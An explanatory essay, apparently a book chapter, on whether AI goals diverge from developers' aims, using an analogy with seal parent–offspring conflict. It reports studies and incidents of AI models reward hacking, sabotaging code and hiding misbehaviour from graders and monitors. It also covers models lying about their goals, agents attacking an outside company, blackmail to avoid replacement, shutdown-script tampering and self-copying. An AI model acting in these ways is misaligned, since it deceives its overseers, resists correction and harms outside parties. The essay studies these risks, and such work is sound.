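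Developers can probably remove a copied motive if they notice it. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding stories about good AIs only in the last tenth of pretraining. But a developer who removed a model's ambition this way would have to test for it again after every later round of training, since 164 examples were enough to reverse the preference of Baines and colleagues' charter model.

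## Can training make an AI's goals diverge from its developers' aims?

Training can also give a model goals that it did not copy from anyone. This requires only a gap between what the developers want and what they measure, not reproductive interests on either side.

Checking every attempt by hand would take too long, so developers train a model on a score that usually goes with the outcome they want. If they want working software, for example, they might score the model on whether its code passes automatic tests. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever in the model's weights led to high scores. If code that doesn't work also passes the tests, training strengthens whatever produced that code too. The model may end up with the goal of passing tests, or of achieving something else that went with passing them in training, and write working software only when doing so helps it reach that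 goal.

AI researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a model on coding problems that it could pass in two ways without solving them. It could end the program before any test had run, or it could recognise the test inputs and return the expected answers.

Here the score is flawed because it rewards programs that don't work. A good score can also teach the wrong goal. Suppose a navigation assistant earns points only for finding the fastest route, and in every training city the fastest route uses the motorway. A model that learned to find fast routes will get the same score as one that learned to prefer motorways. The two will choose different routes only in a city where the motorway is jammed. The grader made no mistakes, so the developers needed more varied training cities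 rather than a better grader.

The practice examples in Baines and colleagues' ship-dispatching experiment had the same weakness, since fair rules and profit led to the same choices.

### Scores and values

AI training has a close parallel to the feeding example. Suppose developers ask an AI agent to repair an online shop's software, which sometimes charges customers twice. A simple grader runs some tests and awards 10 points if they pass. The figures in the table are invented, and a negative value means the developers would rather the agent had done nothing.

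| Action | Value to the developers | Score from a simple grader | Score from a better grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the fault | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Copy the tests' expected answers into the program | −5 | +10 | −10 |
| Make the program stop before the tests run | −8 | +10 | −10 |
| Repair the fault but switch off a security check | −20 | +10 | +10 |
| Warn the developers about a second fault | +4 | 0 | 0 |

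The zone of conflict is the set of actions with a positive score and a negative value. With the simple grader, it contains three actions. The better grader tries inputs the agent has not seen and checks that every test ran, so it takes points off for two of these actions and leaves only one in the zone. But the remaining action is the most harmful of the three, so the size of the zone is a poor guide to the danger. There is also a milder problem outside the zone, since the developers would like a warning about the second fault but training gives the agent no reason to provide one.

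The simple grader gives 10 points for either a successful honest repair or a successful trick, so training favours whichever succeeds more often. Suppose that in 100 attempts the agent tries an honest repair 95 times and succeeds 19 times, and uses a trick 5 times and always succeeds. Honest attempts average 190 ÷ 95 = 2 points, tricks average 10, and all attempts together average 240 ÷ 100 = 2.4. Common training methods strengthen behaviour that scores above the average and weaken behaviour that scores below it, so the agent uses tricks more often. This raises the average, and honest attempts fall further below it.

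A grader can prevent this without catching every trick. If it catches a trick with probability *d* and then takes away 10 points, tricks earn an average of 10(1 − *d*) − 10*d* = 10 − 20*d* points. That is less than the 2 points for honest attempts once *d* is above 0.4. If the task is impossible, honest attempts earn nothing, so the grader has to catch more than half of the tricks. Jose and Stastny's problems were impossible because the tests contained deliberately wrong answers that no correct program could match. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it ended up cheating almost every time.

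Heavier penalties can only partly make up for poor detection. If the grader catches only one trick in five, a penalty of more than 30 points makes tricks earn less than honest attempts, but no penalty affects a trick that the grader never catches. In Lo and Zhao's model, strong penalties combined with imperfect evaluation can favour AI that evades control or only appears to comply. They cite an experiment in which developers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models concealed the misbehaviour instead of giving it up.

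### Selection among motives

Scores can show which actions training favours, but not why an AI takes them. In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the "behavioral selection model" to predict an AI's motives from its training. It focuses on cognitive patterns, the internal processes that drive the AI's actions. Training strengthens patterns that lead to high-scoring actions, so the patterns that still have influence afterward tend to be those whose actions led to their selection.

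*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by one of the two, describes three kinds of motive that do well under this kind of selection. A "fitness-seeker" wants reward, or continued influence, for its own sake. A "schemer" has some other long-term goal and seeks a high score so that it will be released and gain more power to pursue that goal. A "kludge" is a bundle of narrower aims that happened to score well, such as flattering the user and copying test answers into programs.

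A schemer, a fitness-seeker and a kludge would all behave the same way during training, including cheating whenever that raised their reward. After release, a schemer might disable the systems that monitor it. A capable fitness-seeker might find new ways to get its reward, such as tampering with the grader. A kludge would probably repeat the kinds of cheating it learned in training, and is less likely to carry out a plan unlike anything in its training. A developer who sees a model cheat therefore can't tell from that alone which of these dangers to expect.

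Training an AI by awarding points for its behaviour resembles natural selection. In simple models of both, a behaviour becomes more common in proportion to how far its results, measured in points or offspring, exceed the average. Both can also produce motives that differ from what was selected for, as natural selection did with people's desire for status.

But unlike a seal pup, a cognitive pattern has no relatives whose losses count against it. Training selects against harm to the developers only as far as the grader detects and penalises it. This selection also ends when training does, although the model continues to act.

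Another limit of the behavioral selection model, according to the follow-up, is that it leaves out reflection. An AI that thinks about its own goals might revise them, and the author suspects that reflection could turn out to be the main source of AI motives. AI systems that remember more and communicate with one another might also acquire motives from each other after release, much as people acquire them from their culture.

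Someone who accepts step 2 can accept all this, since the model describes selection for score within a training run, not selection for copies. But the model weakens step 4, because a motive selected for score will conflict with the developers' aims wherever the score differs from what they value.

### From cheating to sabotage

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on coding tests can lead to much worse behaviour in an AI model. They gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks in which cheating worked. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model learned to cheat and also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined criminals and pretend to share its developers' values. When it was asked about its goals,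 its private reasoning gave its goal as hacking Anthropic's servers, but it falsely answered that it wanted to help people, although nobody had trained it to deceive.

According to Evoke Security's blog (2025), the model engaged in such pretence in 50% of its responses, and 12% of the time it sabotaged code in a way that would make cheating harder to detect. These rates come from tests that gave the model an opportunity to misbehave, so they don't show how often it would do so in ordinary use.

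*Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* lists three remedies that worked in the study. The first was to prevent the cheating. The second was safety training based on human feedback, provided it covered diverse situations. Ordinary safety training had made the model behave well in conversation but not in programming work. The third, inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. Particle News' *Anthropic study ties reward hacking to broad misalignment* says that this reduced the wider misbehaviour by roughly 75–90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. Prompts that strictly forbade cheating made the wider misbehaviour worse.

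This is probably because cheating teaches a model to disobey only when it has been told not to cheat. The insecure-code experiments described earlier fit this explanation, since writing insecure code did not make models malicious when the user had asked for it.

Training rewarded one narrow kind of unwanted act, and the model began to commit other kinds that training had never rewarded. The zone of conflict can therefore include more than the unwanted acts that training rewards.

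The effect is less consistent in other models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four publicly available models. In one version, they taught the models about the tricks through artificial documents, then trained each model twice. Two of the four learned to cheat. In one later test, an AI trading assistant could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the law. The smaller of the two cheating models framed the colleague 65% of the time after one training run and 39% after the other, while the larger did so 25% and 15% of the time. Rates on most of the other tests were much lower.

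Jose and Stastny reproduced both the wider misbehaviour and the benefit of inoculation prompting in a different public model. They note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the prompting. Anthropic reports that longer training sometimes weakens the effect. Reward hacking can clearly lead to wider misbehaviour, but nobody can yet predict how much a particular model will show or how well permission to cheat will prevent it.

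### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

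The agents' main motive for the attack seemed to be to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many of them had received impossible tasks, which OpenAI had not intended, so honest work could earn them nothing, as in the example above. The attack was clearly bad for OpenAI and Hugging Face. Some agents recognised that it was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway.

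The desire for a high score does not obviously explain everything the agents did. Some took part in experiments to produce information for the group, even though doing so could have made them fail their own tasks. METR's report covers what the agents did and wrote, but not earlier incidents during training, so it can't establish that rewarded cheating caused the attack.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 sets of tasks that they knew were open to cheating, then placed it in simulations based on recent incidents. The model never made an unauthorised attack before this training, but afterwards, in the simulations, it attacked outside companies' systems, sometimes after concluding that they were real. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score.

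The same model appeared well behaved when a test had no clear grader. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or wanted reward beyond the current task. In the behavioral selection model's terms, it resembled a fitness-seeker that cared only about its current score. Qi and colleagues call reward hacking in training a plausible risk factor behind the real incidents. That caution seems right, because they showed that such training can produce this behaviour in one model, not that it did so in OpenAI's agents.

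### Can developers repair these faults?

One could accept everything so far and still reply that a proxy goal is an engineering fault, which developers will learn to repair.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) give this reply its best support. They chose ten known failures, including reward hacking, deception, power seeking and sycophancy, and assigned a team of five AI agents to each. For up to 48 hours, each agent proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again. The researchers rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

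The researchers also made it hard to succeed by exploiting a single test. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and for each one they measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the method had closed. They then took the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved would get 0. A method that closed 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks would get the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, which is 0.4, although the ordinary average is 0.57.

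For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. With about 60 hours and 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 raised that model's alignment score to 65%. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training.

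A "mitigated" fault may be only partly fixed. In follow-up runs on sycophancy, the agents closed less than a third of the gap. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that can produce reward hacking. Some of the agents assigned to fix such faults also cheated. The researchers caught this in 39 of 1,601 attempts, 26 of which involved resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Still, the results suggest that developers can reduce many faults quickly and cheaply once they can measure them.

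Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to improve when no benchmark measures a failure. Whether developers can repair a fault therefore depends largely on whether they can find it, and some repairs make faults harder to find.

In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard test questions were misaligned. The figure rose to 25% when the researchers asked for answers in a format resembling computer code. Models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour could also pass the standard tests but misbehave after code-related cues, so a developer who used only those tests would have thought the later training had fixed the problem.

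Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness. Instructions that resembled the permission given in training could bring the misbehaviour back, even if they meant the opposite. *Countdown-Code* (2026) is more encouraging, because two small models that cheated nearly 100% of the time with a permissive instruction almost never cheated without it. But that experiment did not test similar instructions, so the two results are compatible.

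Jose and Stastny tried to give models permission to reward hack before they learned to do it. They trained the models on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The models then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning, so the training seemed to have worked. But it made misalignment worse once the models had learned to cheat. They scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that hadn't been trained on the documents.

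Some tests missed these faults, but the researchers found them with others because they knew where to look, which developers of commercial models may not know. Qi and colleagues say normal behavioural tests make it very hard to tell that their reward-seeking model is misaligned. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic admits that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company has since added tests for such behaviour, including a hacking task with no permitted solution.

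In Anthropic's case, the fault was discovered only after the incidents. Discovering faults this late may be acceptable when they cause limited damage at first, but it would not help with a fault whose first visible effect was a disaster.

Developers may be able to get earlier warning. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a measurable sign that a model is starting to pursue its score. The sign appeared about 40 training steps before the model started to cheat at coding and about 45 steps before a rise in misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. Across saved versions of the model, it explained 77% of the variation in those answers. Part of this correlation could exist because both increased during training, although the order in which they appeared suggests a closer connection. The researchers measured the sign using coding tricks they already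 knew about, so it might not help detect unfamiliar kinds of cheating.

### How this conflict compares with a child's

An AI with a proxy goal will conflict with its developers over decisions where the highest-scoring option isn't the one they want. Most of these conflicts are probably small, such as whether to fix a program or just make the tests pass. But while a mother seal and her pup agree on the most important decisions, nothing guarantees that an AI and its developers will. As developers improve their graders, the remaining conflicts will be the hardest to detect, and some could be serious.

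A pup's relatedness to its siblings limits how much it should take. A proxy goal has no such limit, but some proxy goals are easy to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares them to hunger, which does little harm when food is cheap. These unintended preferences become dangerous if getting around the developers' control is the best way to satisfy them. For instance, an agent that wants a high score might have no reason to attack anyone if it could also get full marks by reporting that its task was impossible. The developers would lose nothing by granting the points, so the two sides would have no conflict over them. This would not work for an insatiable goal. Developers also can't give out points unconditionally during training, because the model learns nothing from points that don't depend on its behaviour.

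Developers are much better placed than a parent seal to remove the conflict. They can improve the grader, vary the examples or retrain the model, and for known faults this may take only days. But each repair trains the model further towards a score, so it can give the model a new proxy goal, such as appearing to be repaired.

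## Would an AI resist its developers as a means to some other goal?

An AI could come into conflict with its developers even if it had exactly the goal they meant to give it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates this with a robot that fetches coffee. Nobody gave the robot a wish to live, but, as he puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." The robot therefore has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

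Suppose people switch the robot off on 10 of every 100 trips, and it delivers the coffee on the other 90. If it secretly disabled its off switch, it would deliver all 100 coffees. A robot that valued only delivering coffee would therefore do better to disable the switch, even though it placed no value on itself.

The robot gains by tampering only if that makes a shutdown less likely, so the chance of getting caught matters too. Suppose people turn the robot off whenever they catch it tampering with the switch. If they catch it on 5 trips in 100, it delivers 95 coffees and still gains. If they catch it on 20, it delivers only 80 and would do better to leave the switch alone.

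### Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument

For the robot, staying in operation is an instrumental goal, one that it pursues because doing so helps it achieve another goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems with harmless goals could do harm by pursuing instrumental goals like this one. He expected advanced systems of any design to protect themselves, acquire resources and improve themselves unless their designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies, which he called "drives".

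The philosopher Nick Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, because not filing would get in the way of many things they want, but nobody has a drive to do it. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so we can't assume that a very intelligent AI would want what wise people want. We can still predict some of its behaviour, because certain instrumental goals help with a wide range of final goals.

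An agent whose goal extends into the future has an instrumental reason to survive and to keep its present goals. A coffee robot that let people turn it into a tea robot would deliver less coffee, so it has a reason to resist the change. Bostrom thinks keeping its goals may matter more to a software agent than the survival of any particular machine it runs on.

Resources are useful for nearly everything, and even a modest goal may not limit how many an agent wants. Bostrom imagines an AI that has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32, and then to check again. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if checking has no downside for the AI and it has nothing better to do, it will continue.

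Bostrom adds qualifications. An agent that lacks the technology to gather resources easily might find that getting more isn't worth the effort, and strong rivals might leave it nothing to take. An agent might even change its own goals, for example by making itself value keeping promises so that others will trust it.

Geoffrey Hinton said in Quanta Magazine's April 2026 essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* that any agent intelligent enough to form subgoals will realise it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. He concluded that such an agent will derive the goal of survival even if nobody supplies it.

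The argument has four premises: that the AI has a goal that extends into the future; that staying switched on, keeping its goals or gaining resources would help it achieve that goal; that the AI can work this out; and that nothing else it values outweighs the benefit.

In the same essay, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replies that people don't behave like this. A friend who goes to get you a coffee doesn't first try to acquire all the world's resources. She is right about people, but Bostrom could answer that owning a coffee plantation would hardly improve your friend's chance of bringing you a cup, and that your friend also cares about many other things. Her example counts against the argument only if AI will have similarly modest tasks or similarly varied values.

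An AI doesn't have to care about its survival to resist its developers. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argues that a system can care about its survival only if it has to maintain itself, as a living body does. Survival would then have to be its most basic goal, not a subgoal. This may be true of caring, but a chess program needs no body or feelings to defend its queen. It does so because losing the queen makes checkmate less likely, and a robot could defend its power supply in the same way.

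### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They asked which actions are best for most of the goals an agent could have.

A small decision tree illustrates their method. A robot can let someone switch it off permanently, or it can stay on. If it stays on, it chooses one of three permanent jobs: cleaning the kitchen, tending the garden or guarding the door. A reward function gives each of the four final outcomes a number, and the robot acts to reach the outcome with the highest one.

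There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four outcomes (being off and the three jobs). Being off gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and one of the jobs gets it in the other 18. Staying on is therefore best for 75% of these reward functions, although none of them rewards survival itself.

The proof takes each assignment in which being off is best and swaps the reward for being off with the reward for cleaning the kitchen, which makes staying on best. No two of these swaps produce the same assignment, so staying on must be best in at least as many assignments as being off. It is best in more, because there are also assignments in which the garden or the door is best. With 99 jobs available instead of three, staying on would be best in 99% of assignments.

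Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by the best result an agent can reach from its current state, averaged over many reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a robot that can choose the best of three outcomes has more power than one that is off, because it can expect a reward of 3/4 rather than 1/2.

The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends on a single final screen, but a player who survives can still reach thousands of other situations. For most reward functions, the best strategy is to avoid the ghost, even though most of these functions are unrelated to the game's usual score.

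The theorem covers agents that always choose perfectly, in a world with a finite number of states that they can fully observe. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. A robot that cared only about the next moment would compare being off with just one other state, being on and about to choose a job. Each state would have the higher reward in half of all possible reward assignments, so the preference for staying on would disappear. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold for imperfect agents, but they have not proved it. They also conjecture, but have not proved, that such agents would gather resources at other people's expense.

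The most important assumption for AI developers is in the word "most", which gives equal weight to every way of assigning the rewards. Developers don't choose goals at random, so they could aim for one of the 6 assignments in which being off is best, just as people easily write words even though most strings of letters are not words. The theorem is more worrying if they miss, because an unintended goal might be more likely to favour staying on. But unintended goals aren't random either, since they come from particular flaws in training, such as a grader that rewards tricks.

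### Would random goals lead to survival?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve many of his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. Likewise, an AI that only wanted to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by developing new technology first.

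In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires. If she faces a single choice between two actions, she is as likely to prefer one as the other. But he finds that in more complicated choices, she is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, actions that give her more choices later, and, in many cases, actions that preserve her desires.

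A simple case illustrates the last tendency. Sia can keep her desires and then pick whichever of two prizes she prefers, or she can change her desires and be certain to get the first prize. Two of the three possible outcomes require her to keep her desires, so if each outcome is equally likely to be her favourite, she will keep them two times in three.

However, a preference for more choices can lead an AI to risk its survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a 1-in-6 chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Playing opens up many possible plans and the safe option only one, so if her desires are random, she will usually play.

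Gallow concludes that these tendencies give at best weak support to the prediction that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He assumes random desires only for the sake of argument, and thinks it reasonable to suppose that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do it. But this also supports Russell's argument, because developers train AI to finish software projects and win customers, and a shutdown usually gets in the way of such goals. An AI that wants to finish a project would have much the same reason to avoid shutdown as the coffee robot, whatever Sia would do.

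### How much harm would an AI accept?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that even an AI that wants power may not want much of it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Anyone who predicts that AI will disempower humanity has to show that it would seek power to a catastrophic degree, however much that harmed people.

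He says this could happen if an AI gave far too little weight to the harm it does, or if it valued its goal so highly that the goal outweighed even a normal concern for people.

The coffee robot illustrates both. Suppose each coffee is worth 10 points to it, and deceiving people about the off switch counts as −5. Tampering with the switch would raise its chance of delivering the coffee from 0.9 to 1, which is worth 1 point, so it leaves the switch alone. If deception counted as only −0.5, it would tamper. It would also tamper if deception still counted as −5 but a coffee were worth 1,000 points, because the gain would then be 100.

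Thorstad doubts that training will go wrong on the scale needed for catastrophe. The known examples mostly involve simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that was supposed to open chests with keys but learned to collect the keys instead. Language models understand what people mean much better than such systems do. Russell imagined an AI that gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. When Thorstad suggested this plan to GPT-4o, the model rejected it for sensible moral reasons.

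But a sensible answer in conversation is weak evidence of what a model will do. The retrained ship-dispatching model still described the fair rules as its preference, though it had largely stopped following them.

Still, Thorstad is right that a prediction of catastrophe needs a much stronger premise than "power is useful". A weaker premise is enough to refute the claim that AI would conflict with its developers less than children do with their parents (step 4). An AI that disabled a monitoring system to finish its work sooner would be in serious conflict with its developers, even if it had no interest in ruling anyone.

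### Could an AI work out what to do?

Heylighen argues that no real agent could do the reasoning that the argument requires. An AI that tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, software bugs and countless other things, as well as how the remedies interact. For example, replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but increases the risk of rust.

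The number of possible plans quickly becomes unmanageable. If an agent had 10 options at each of 30 steps, it would have 10³⁰ plans to compare. A computer that checked a billion billion plans every second would need about 32,000 years. A closely related difficulty, which AI researchers call the frame problem, is telling which of endlessly many facts matter to a decision. Heylighen thinks that people and language models cope because they have many competing values, which rule out most options before they consider them. An AI that served one overriding goal would lack this advantage.

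This is a good objection to the idea of a perfect maximiser, and a reason to be cautious about applying Turner and colleagues' theorem to real systems. But an AI can resist shutdown without a perfect plan. Chess programs beat every grandmaster even though chess has far too many possible games to search. An AI also doesn't have to list every obstacle to notice one. It could read an email saying that it will be shut down at five o'clock. Heylighen himself says that language models are good at focusing on what is relevant, and a shutdown is clearly relevant to an unfinished task.

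He could reply that a model's learned values also limit which steps it considers. A model designing a paperclip factory will not suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. This argument is reassuring about bizarre plans, but less so about resistance to replacement, because such resistance is common in human writing.

### HAL and the off switch

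In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL 9000 learns that the crew plans to disconnect it and starts killing them. In the March 2026 essay *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, Boudry argues that people find this behaviour natural because they project the motives of evolved animals onto machines. Animals carry goals from one situation to the next, and nearly all of these goals depend on staying alive. A chess program has the "goal" of winning only within a game, and it will not resist if someone unplugs it just before checkmate.

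Boudry challenges the premise that an AI has a lasting goal. In the version on Human Progress, a website about long-term improvements in human life, he recommends that developers give an AI conditional, time-limited goals, which it should pursue only while it is running and always subject to further instructions. For the coffee robot, this could mean counting only the trips on which nobody uses the off switch. The robot would then deliver coffee on every trip that counts, whether or not it tampers with the switch, so it would gain nothing by tampering.

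This is a good answer to anyone who thinks every intelligent agent must resist shutdown. The chess program is a weaker example, because none of its moves could stop someone from unplugging it. Boudry also suggests setting the AI's reward to zero if it ever resists, but in training this works only when developers detect the resistance.

It is hard to set a reward that makes an AI accept shutdown. Suppose a robot gets 10 points for fetching a coffee and some number of points when someone switches it off. If that number is below 10, the robot still gains by preventing shutdown. If it is above 10, the robot does better by pressing the switch itself or provoking someone else to press it. At exactly 10, the robot is indifferent to shutdown, so it has no reason to report a broken switch. Boudry's conditional goal doesn't give it a reason either. A robot that wanted its developers to be able to correct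 it would leave the switch alone and tell them if the switch stopped working.

Developers can write a time limit into an instruction, but the goal a model has depends on its training. Developers may also want AI that works for longer without supervision. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) points out that the software around current agents generally sets their objectives and stopping points, much as Boudry would like. But Shkolnikov expects agents to move towards keeping information from one task to the next and running between tasks. Survival would then be useful for more of their goals.

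### Tests of models that face shutdown

Several groups have tested whether models resist shutdown or replacement. The best-known tests used models from 2024 and 2025, which newer models have since surpassed, so the results are better evidence of how resistance can arise than of how common it is now.

Quanta Magazine describes a test by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The researchers told a chatbot to advance renewable energy in the long term and said that nothing else mattered. A company email then told it that the company no longer shared this aim and would shut it down. The email also explained how the chatbot might copy itself to another server. Hinton has told a similar story, in which a chatbot copied itself, as evidence that AI does not want to be shut down.

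The essay's objection is that the chatbot cared only because a human had told it to. But the researchers had told it to care about renewable energy, not about itself, which is the situation Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind. The objection is stronger against the wording of the test, because few users tell a chatbot that nothing else matters, and the email had already supplied the means of escape.

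In June 2025, Anthropic published a study in which models worked for fictional companies and faced replacement or a conflict between their goals and the company's. In one scenario, which Boudry describes in his essay for Human Progress, Claude oversees a company's email and learns that a new executive plans to wipe it at 5 pm. It finds evidence that he is having an affair and threatens to expose him unless he cancels the wipe. Boudry interprets this as role-play, because almost every detail of the story pointed towards blackmail.

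An AI has an instrumental reason to resist replacement if the new system would abandon its goal, but not if the new system would pursue that goal equally well. Blackmail in the second case would suggest role-play or a fear of death copied from human writing. How often models blackmail also depends heavily on training, as Anthropic's later experiment with stories about admirable AIs showed.

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a simpler test in 2025. Models worked through a series of maths problems and learned that the computer would shut down before they finished. Some of them altered the shutdown program and carried on. Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that Palisade had given unclear instructions, telling the models both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the DeepMind researchers stated that the shutdown took priority, the interference stopped.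 Palisade later reported that some models interfered even when it explicitly told them not to.

The DeepMind explanation is a good reason to doubt that the models wanted to live. It weakens the instrumental argument much less, because that argument predicts only that a model that puts its task first will treat a shutdown as an obstacle. If a clear instruction changes that priority, the model no longer has that reason to resist.

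More recent evidence comes from outside these staged stories. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have used unauthorised access as a way to learn how their test was scored. Qi and colleagues' reward-seeking model also attacked outside companies in simulations, but did not appear to try to preserve itself. This would make sense if the model cared only about its current task, since access to other computers could help with that task but surviving after it ended could not.

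### How this conflict compares with a child's

A seal pup should take a feed if the benefit to itself is greater than the loss to its siblings multiplied by *r*, its relatedness to them, which depends on their parents. Similarly, an AI with an instrumental reason to resist its developers will do so if the gain to its goal is greater than the harm to people multiplied by the weight its values give to that harm. The gain depends on what the goal is, how far into the future it extends and how likely resistance is to succeed. The weight depends on the AI's training.

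An AI like this would contest relatively few decisions, but these would include whether to shut it down, whether to retrain it, and how much money and computing power it may use. Developers rely on shutdown and retraining to settle their other disagreements with an AI, so if it resisted these measures, a small fault elsewhere could become permanent.

An AI and its developers share no genes that would limit their conflict. If the AI's values also give no weight to harm, only practical obstacles hold it back, such as the chance of getting caught and its need for people to run its hardware. These obstacles would shrink as the AI became more capable and less dependent. In weaning, by contrast, a pup's growing independence eventually ends its conflict with its mother over milk. An AI might cooperate while resistance would fail, then stop once resistance could succeed, without any change in its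 goals. Bostrom warns that this could happen with an AI that treats people well only because doing so is useful.

Developers could remove the conflict completely by making an AI that wants them to be able to correct it. But an AI that already has other goals may have an instrumental reason to prevent developers from adding this one, so they would need to add it before the AI can stop them.

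## What changes if AI systems copy themselves?

So far, people have done the copying. Developers decide which models to run and which to build on, so whatever they reward serves an AI lineage's reproductive interests. This would change if AI systems could spread without anyone's permission.

A lineage of self-copying AI systems would have reproductive interests in the sense that animals do if its copies differed in ways that later copies inherit, and those differences affected how widely each version spread. Suppose a program earns money online and uses it to rent servers for more copies of itself, and one version also pays for backups. If versions with backups survive more often when people shut servers down, most of the later programs will have backups. This can happen without any of the programs wanting to reproduce, just as it does with flu viruses.

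Self-copying differs from a company starting a million copies of a chatbot, because the company chooses the number to suit its customers and can stop the copies whenever it likes. The company's copies are also identical, so selection can't favor some over others. Boudry and Friederich point out that nobody knows where the variation among AI systems would come from. Cells make at most about one error for every ten billion DNA letters they copy. Computers make errors too, but a random error in a model's weights would probably have no effect or do harm. Further training, edited instructions and the notes that an agent leaves for later copies seem likelier sources of useful variation.

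### Can current systems do it?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on the separate steps they would need to complete to copy themselves, such as renting computers, copying their own weights out of a company's systems and keeping the new copy running. In December 2025 it reported that two leading models had succeeded in more than 60% of these tests. The tests were simplified, and the institute thought an attempt was unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. It had not seen a model try to copy itself unprompted. Models have improved considerably since then, so these results may understate what AI can do now.

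OpenAI's agents showed some of the skills needed for self-replication when they broke into Hugging Face. But Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, notes that the official reports do not suggest they made full copies of themselves. He thinks what spread was closer to a meme, Richard Dawkins's term for an idea that people (or here, agents) pass on. Agents that had gone astray used the message board to persuade others to join them. This kind of spread doesn't require copying weights, so it could begin before self-replication does.

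### When helping people pays

Lo and Zhao built a mathematical model to find out when natural selection would favour AI that helps people rather than harming them.

In the model, an AI instance is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard system. A self-directed instance spends everything it earns on making more instances. An aligned instance spends a fraction *c* of its earnings on a service to people, such as public health work, and so makes fewer instances.

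People can repay the help with a reward *B*, measured as a fraction of an instance's normal earnings, but they sometimes misjudge who deserves it. An aligned instance gets the reward with probability *s*, and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. The difference, 2*s* − 1, measures how accurately people target rewards. It is 0 if they reward at random and 1 if they never make a mistake. Lo and Zhao call this difference *r*, the letter biologists use for relatedness.

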